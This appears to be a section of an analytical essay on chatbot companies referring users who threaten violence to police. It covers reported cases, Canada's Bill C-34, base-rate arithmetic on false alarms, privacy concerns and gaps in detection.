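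IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), relaying a USA Today report, gives a fuller account of a Florida referral. A 25-year-old man had told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend before the end of the month. Federal agents gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office in May. Deputies checked on the woman, who had kept screenshots of his harassment, and arrested the man. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking and making written threats to kill, and received eight years' probation.

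This case is a good example of a referral that reached someone in danger, though it is not certain that an attack would have happened. 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, reports that the man told ChatGPT he had bought several guns and that his lawyer later said he owned none. The same article dates the threat to March. If that date is right, his deadline had passed weeks before the sheriff's office saw the messages.

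Anthropic also reports users to police. In *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, Constantin (2026) reports that deputies in Florida arrested a woman after the company reported a chat in which she allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* describes a man in South Korea who threatened Anthropic's headquarters. Police visited him and found no dangerous materials. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counted two police referrals by the company within six weeks and found no published threshold for either.

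None of these cases proves that a referral averted a mass attack. Proving that would require evidence that the person would have gone through with the attack and that nobody else would have stopped him. The former girlfriend's screenshots might eventually have alerted the police to the Florida man without OpenAI.

### Laws on reporting

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. The bill would set safety requirements for chatbots as well as social media (Government of Canada, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*). The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) reports that chatbot companies would have a duty to act "responsibly" and would need crisis protocols for cases involving violence, self-harm or suicide.

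The provisions on the police in Canada's Bill C-34 seem looser than a requirement to report every threat. Chatbot services would have to be open about their thresholds for reporting a crisis, according to To Do Canada's *What Bill C-34 could mean for children under 16 on social media*. GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* explains that a new commission could issue guidance on when these services should contact law enforcement, and that companies that broke the law could face penalties of up to C$20 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

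The bill has not become law. In early December it was before the House of Commons heritage committee, where the responsible minister had cited Tumbler Ridge to defend the bill (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney said in September that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant this bill or a separate one, according to Karadeglija's *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026).

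Chatbot companies in the United States have no clear legal obligation to report planned violence, according to AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026). The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, which are in an American court, could change that if a judge rejects OpenAI's argument that it owed no duty to warn.

American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they find. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026. A company can therefore report on a large scale, but software can match a known illegal image far more reliably than it can judge whether a user who types a threat means it.

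The wording of a duty to report threats would affect how companies behave. If a company had to report only the threats it happened to find, it would have a reason to look less. A heavy fine for every missed threat would give it a reason to send the police almost everything.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a chatbot has 800 million users, roughly as many as ChatGPT, and one in 10 million is planning an attack. That makes 80 planners. An automated system that detects 90% of them will flag 72. If it also wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else, it will flag about 80,000 innocent people.

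*share of flagged users who are planning an attack = 72 ÷ (72 + 80,000) ≈ 0.09%*

So only about one flagged user in 1,100 is a planner, even though the system wrongly flags just one innocent user in 10,000. All these figures except the number of users are illustrative. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Planners flagged | Innocent people flagged | Planners as a share of those flagged |
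|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | About 80,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Detects all planners | 80 | About 80,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Wrongly flags 0.001% | 72 | About 8,000 | 1 in 110 |
| One planner per million users | 720 | About 80,000 | 1 in 110 |

Detecting every planner barely improves the share. Cutting the false alarms to a tenth improves it tenfold.

The calculation assumes that the system judges each user once, but a system could instead judge each message. ChatGPT handles more than 2.5 billion queries a day, so wrongly flagging 0.01% of them would produce about 250,000 false alarms daily.

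Human review can greatly reduce the share of innocent people among those flagged. Suppose reviewers correctly dismiss 99% of the innocent people and keep 90% of the planners. They are left with about 65 planners and 800 innocent people, or one planner in every 13 people. If a longer investigation then dismisses 90% of the remaining innocent people and again keeps 90% of the planners, the company refers about 58 planners and 80 innocent people to the police.

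Each stage also misses some planners. The software missed eight of the 80, and later stages missed another 14, for a total of 22. The Tumbler Ridge shooter's account was missed at a later stage, when people decided not to refer it after the software had flagged it.

The review also needs enough staff. At 20 minutes each, 80,000 cases would take about 27,000 hours, or a year's work for about 15 people. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages, although the estimated workload seems manageable for a large company. Delays matter because even an accurate referral cannot serve as a warning if it arrives after the attack.

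### Privacy and the case for referral

Michael German, a civil liberties advocate who investigated violent extremism for the FBI, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring is known to produce many false alarms, and that police have often responded badly to the reports they received. OpenAI has cited the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a family. People who fear a visit may also stop talking about violent thoughts altogether, including people whom a conversation would have calmed, and a count of referrals would not show this.

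In Canada the argument has centred on section 51 of Bill C-34, which would require a chatbot service to interrupt a conversation at once if the user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that a company can do this only by monitoring everything. The law firm Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* reads the bill as not requiring companies to search proactively for harmful content.

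A chatbot has to process every message in order to answer it, so it could interrupt a conversation without anyone reading or keeping it. Users lose more privacy when the company stores the conversation, shows it to staff and sends it to the police, but if the company does none of these things, the interruption doesn't warn anyone.

Threat assessors reply that the fear of reporting too much has long had bad results. Before many mass shootings, relatives, teachers or colleagues each saw some of the warning signs, but nobody put them together. One American threat assessment leader told Mother Jones that organisations worry about making a wrongful report until they "talk themselves out of it". The assessors think a company should pass a case to a trained team even if it doesn't know whether the user is dangerous, because the team can find out by talking to his family, school or employer.

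The reply is persuasive if such a team gets the case, because an assessor who makes a few discreet enquiries and closes the file does an innocent person little harm. But the published referrals went to the police or the FBI, and the police may have no such team, or may send armed officers to the home of someone in crisis. The number of false alarms a society should accept therefore depends on what happens to the people reported. Getting 58 warnings would easily justify quiet conversations with 80 innocent people, but it would be much harder to justify holding them for 54 days.

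The logs the company sends may also be incomplete. An officer who read the Florida man's log said it contained his messages but not ChatGPT's replies, and the Brazilian farmer's lawyer makes the same complaint about his client's log. Without the replies, police can't tell whether a user was playing a part in a story or the chatbot had encouraged him, and researchers can't use the record to study uplift.

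### Putting detection into the measure

Most uplift studies score how well people do at a task and ignore whether anyone would have caught them. A measure of net effect has to combine the two:

*net ratio = ratio × (1 − share of attacks stopped only because of chat records)*

That share is the product of several probabilities. Suppose half of the attackers reveal enough to a chatbot to worry a reader, the software flags 90% of those, and reviewers refer half of the flagged cases to the police, who stop half of the people referred. The police then stop about 11% of the attackers, and a ratio of 1.4 falls to about 1.24. In the example with 100 chatbot users, about 12 attacks succeed, compared with 14 without detection and 10 without the chatbot.

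Human uplift trials can't measure this share, because their volunteers repair appliances or plan a charity event, and those conversations contain nothing for a filter to flag. Companies could estimate part of it with a blind test. They would remove the names from conversations that known attackers had before their attacks, mix them with thousands of disturbing but harmless ones, and give them all to reviewers who hadn't seen them before. The test would measure how many attackers and how many innocent people the reviewers referred. It would be much better evidence than OpenAI's assurance about the Tumbler Ridge account, although reviewers might recognise a famous case.

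Estimating how often the police then stop an attack would require following up each referral to record whether the person had a weapon, a target and a date, and whether anybody else had already reported them. OpenAI's promised reports could include the totals without identifying anyone.

A threat assessment team that has already heard from a frightened parent can also ask a chatbot company what it knows about the person. OpenAI (2026) says it may disclose user data without the usual legal process if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. It lists 28 emergency requests from governments for the first half of 2026. These requests avoid much of the false-alarm problem because they start with a person who has already worried somebody.

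### Searches, forums and systems nobody monitors

The baseline needs a detection rate too, since searches and forum posts also leave traces.

| Source of help | What it may record | Who could notice before an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | A few words at a time | The search company, or police who already have a suspect |
| Forum | Posts and private messages | Other members, moderators and undercover officers |
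| Consumer chatbot | Whole conversations | The company's software and reviewers |
| Chatbot on a business account | Whole conversations | Possibly the employer, and rarely the AI company |
| Open-weight model on a private computer | Files on that computer, if the user keeps them | Usually nobody |

An attacker who switches from a search engine to a consumer chatbot probably becomes easier to detect, because a few search terms seldom reveal what he intends. One who switches from a forum may become harder to detect, because an undercover officer can join a forum but not someone else's conversation with a chatbot. The men in Ohio who looked for a bomb-making instructor found someone working for the FBI.

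Business accounts are a gap that has received little attention. More than nine million people use ChatGPT through their employers, under terms that largely keep their conversations from OpenAI. An AI industry source told Mother Jones that this was often "a total blind spot". The gap may be important, because the assessor who described half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots said most concerned possible workplace violence.

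Attackers can also leave a monitored service on purpose. One experienced threat assessor told the magazine that people often work around a ban and carry on. Users learn from every widely reported arrest that the company may be reading their conversations. If rules made companies publish their reporting thresholds, a careful attacker would learn what to avoid typing. He could also run an open-weight model on his own computer, where no company can flag him.

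This displacement could undo much of the benefit. If warnings stopped 30% of the attacks by people on monitored services, a ratio of 1.4 would fall to 0.98 and the chatbots would slightly reduce the number of attacks. If half of those people moved to private models that helped them just as much, warnings would stop only 15% of all the attacks, and the ratio would be 1.19.

Many attackers won't be so careful. Most lone actors have been bad at keeping secrets, and the attackers in Finland, Florida and Tumbler Ridge all used one of the best-known chatbots. Monitoring will catch careless people most often, and their attacks may also have been the most likely to fail anyway. If so, a count of successful referrals would overstate the number of lives saved.

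OpenAI's changes of October 2026 sharpen the trade-off between giving attackers less help and learning about their plans. Constantin reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may suspend an account after several such endings. ChatGPT will also give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, even when that detail is available elsewhere online. This reduces the help an attacker can get and moves away from OpenAI's argument that public information makes no difference. But once ChatGPT ends a conversation, the user reveals nothing more in it, so OpenAI has to decide whether to refer him based on what he has already typed.
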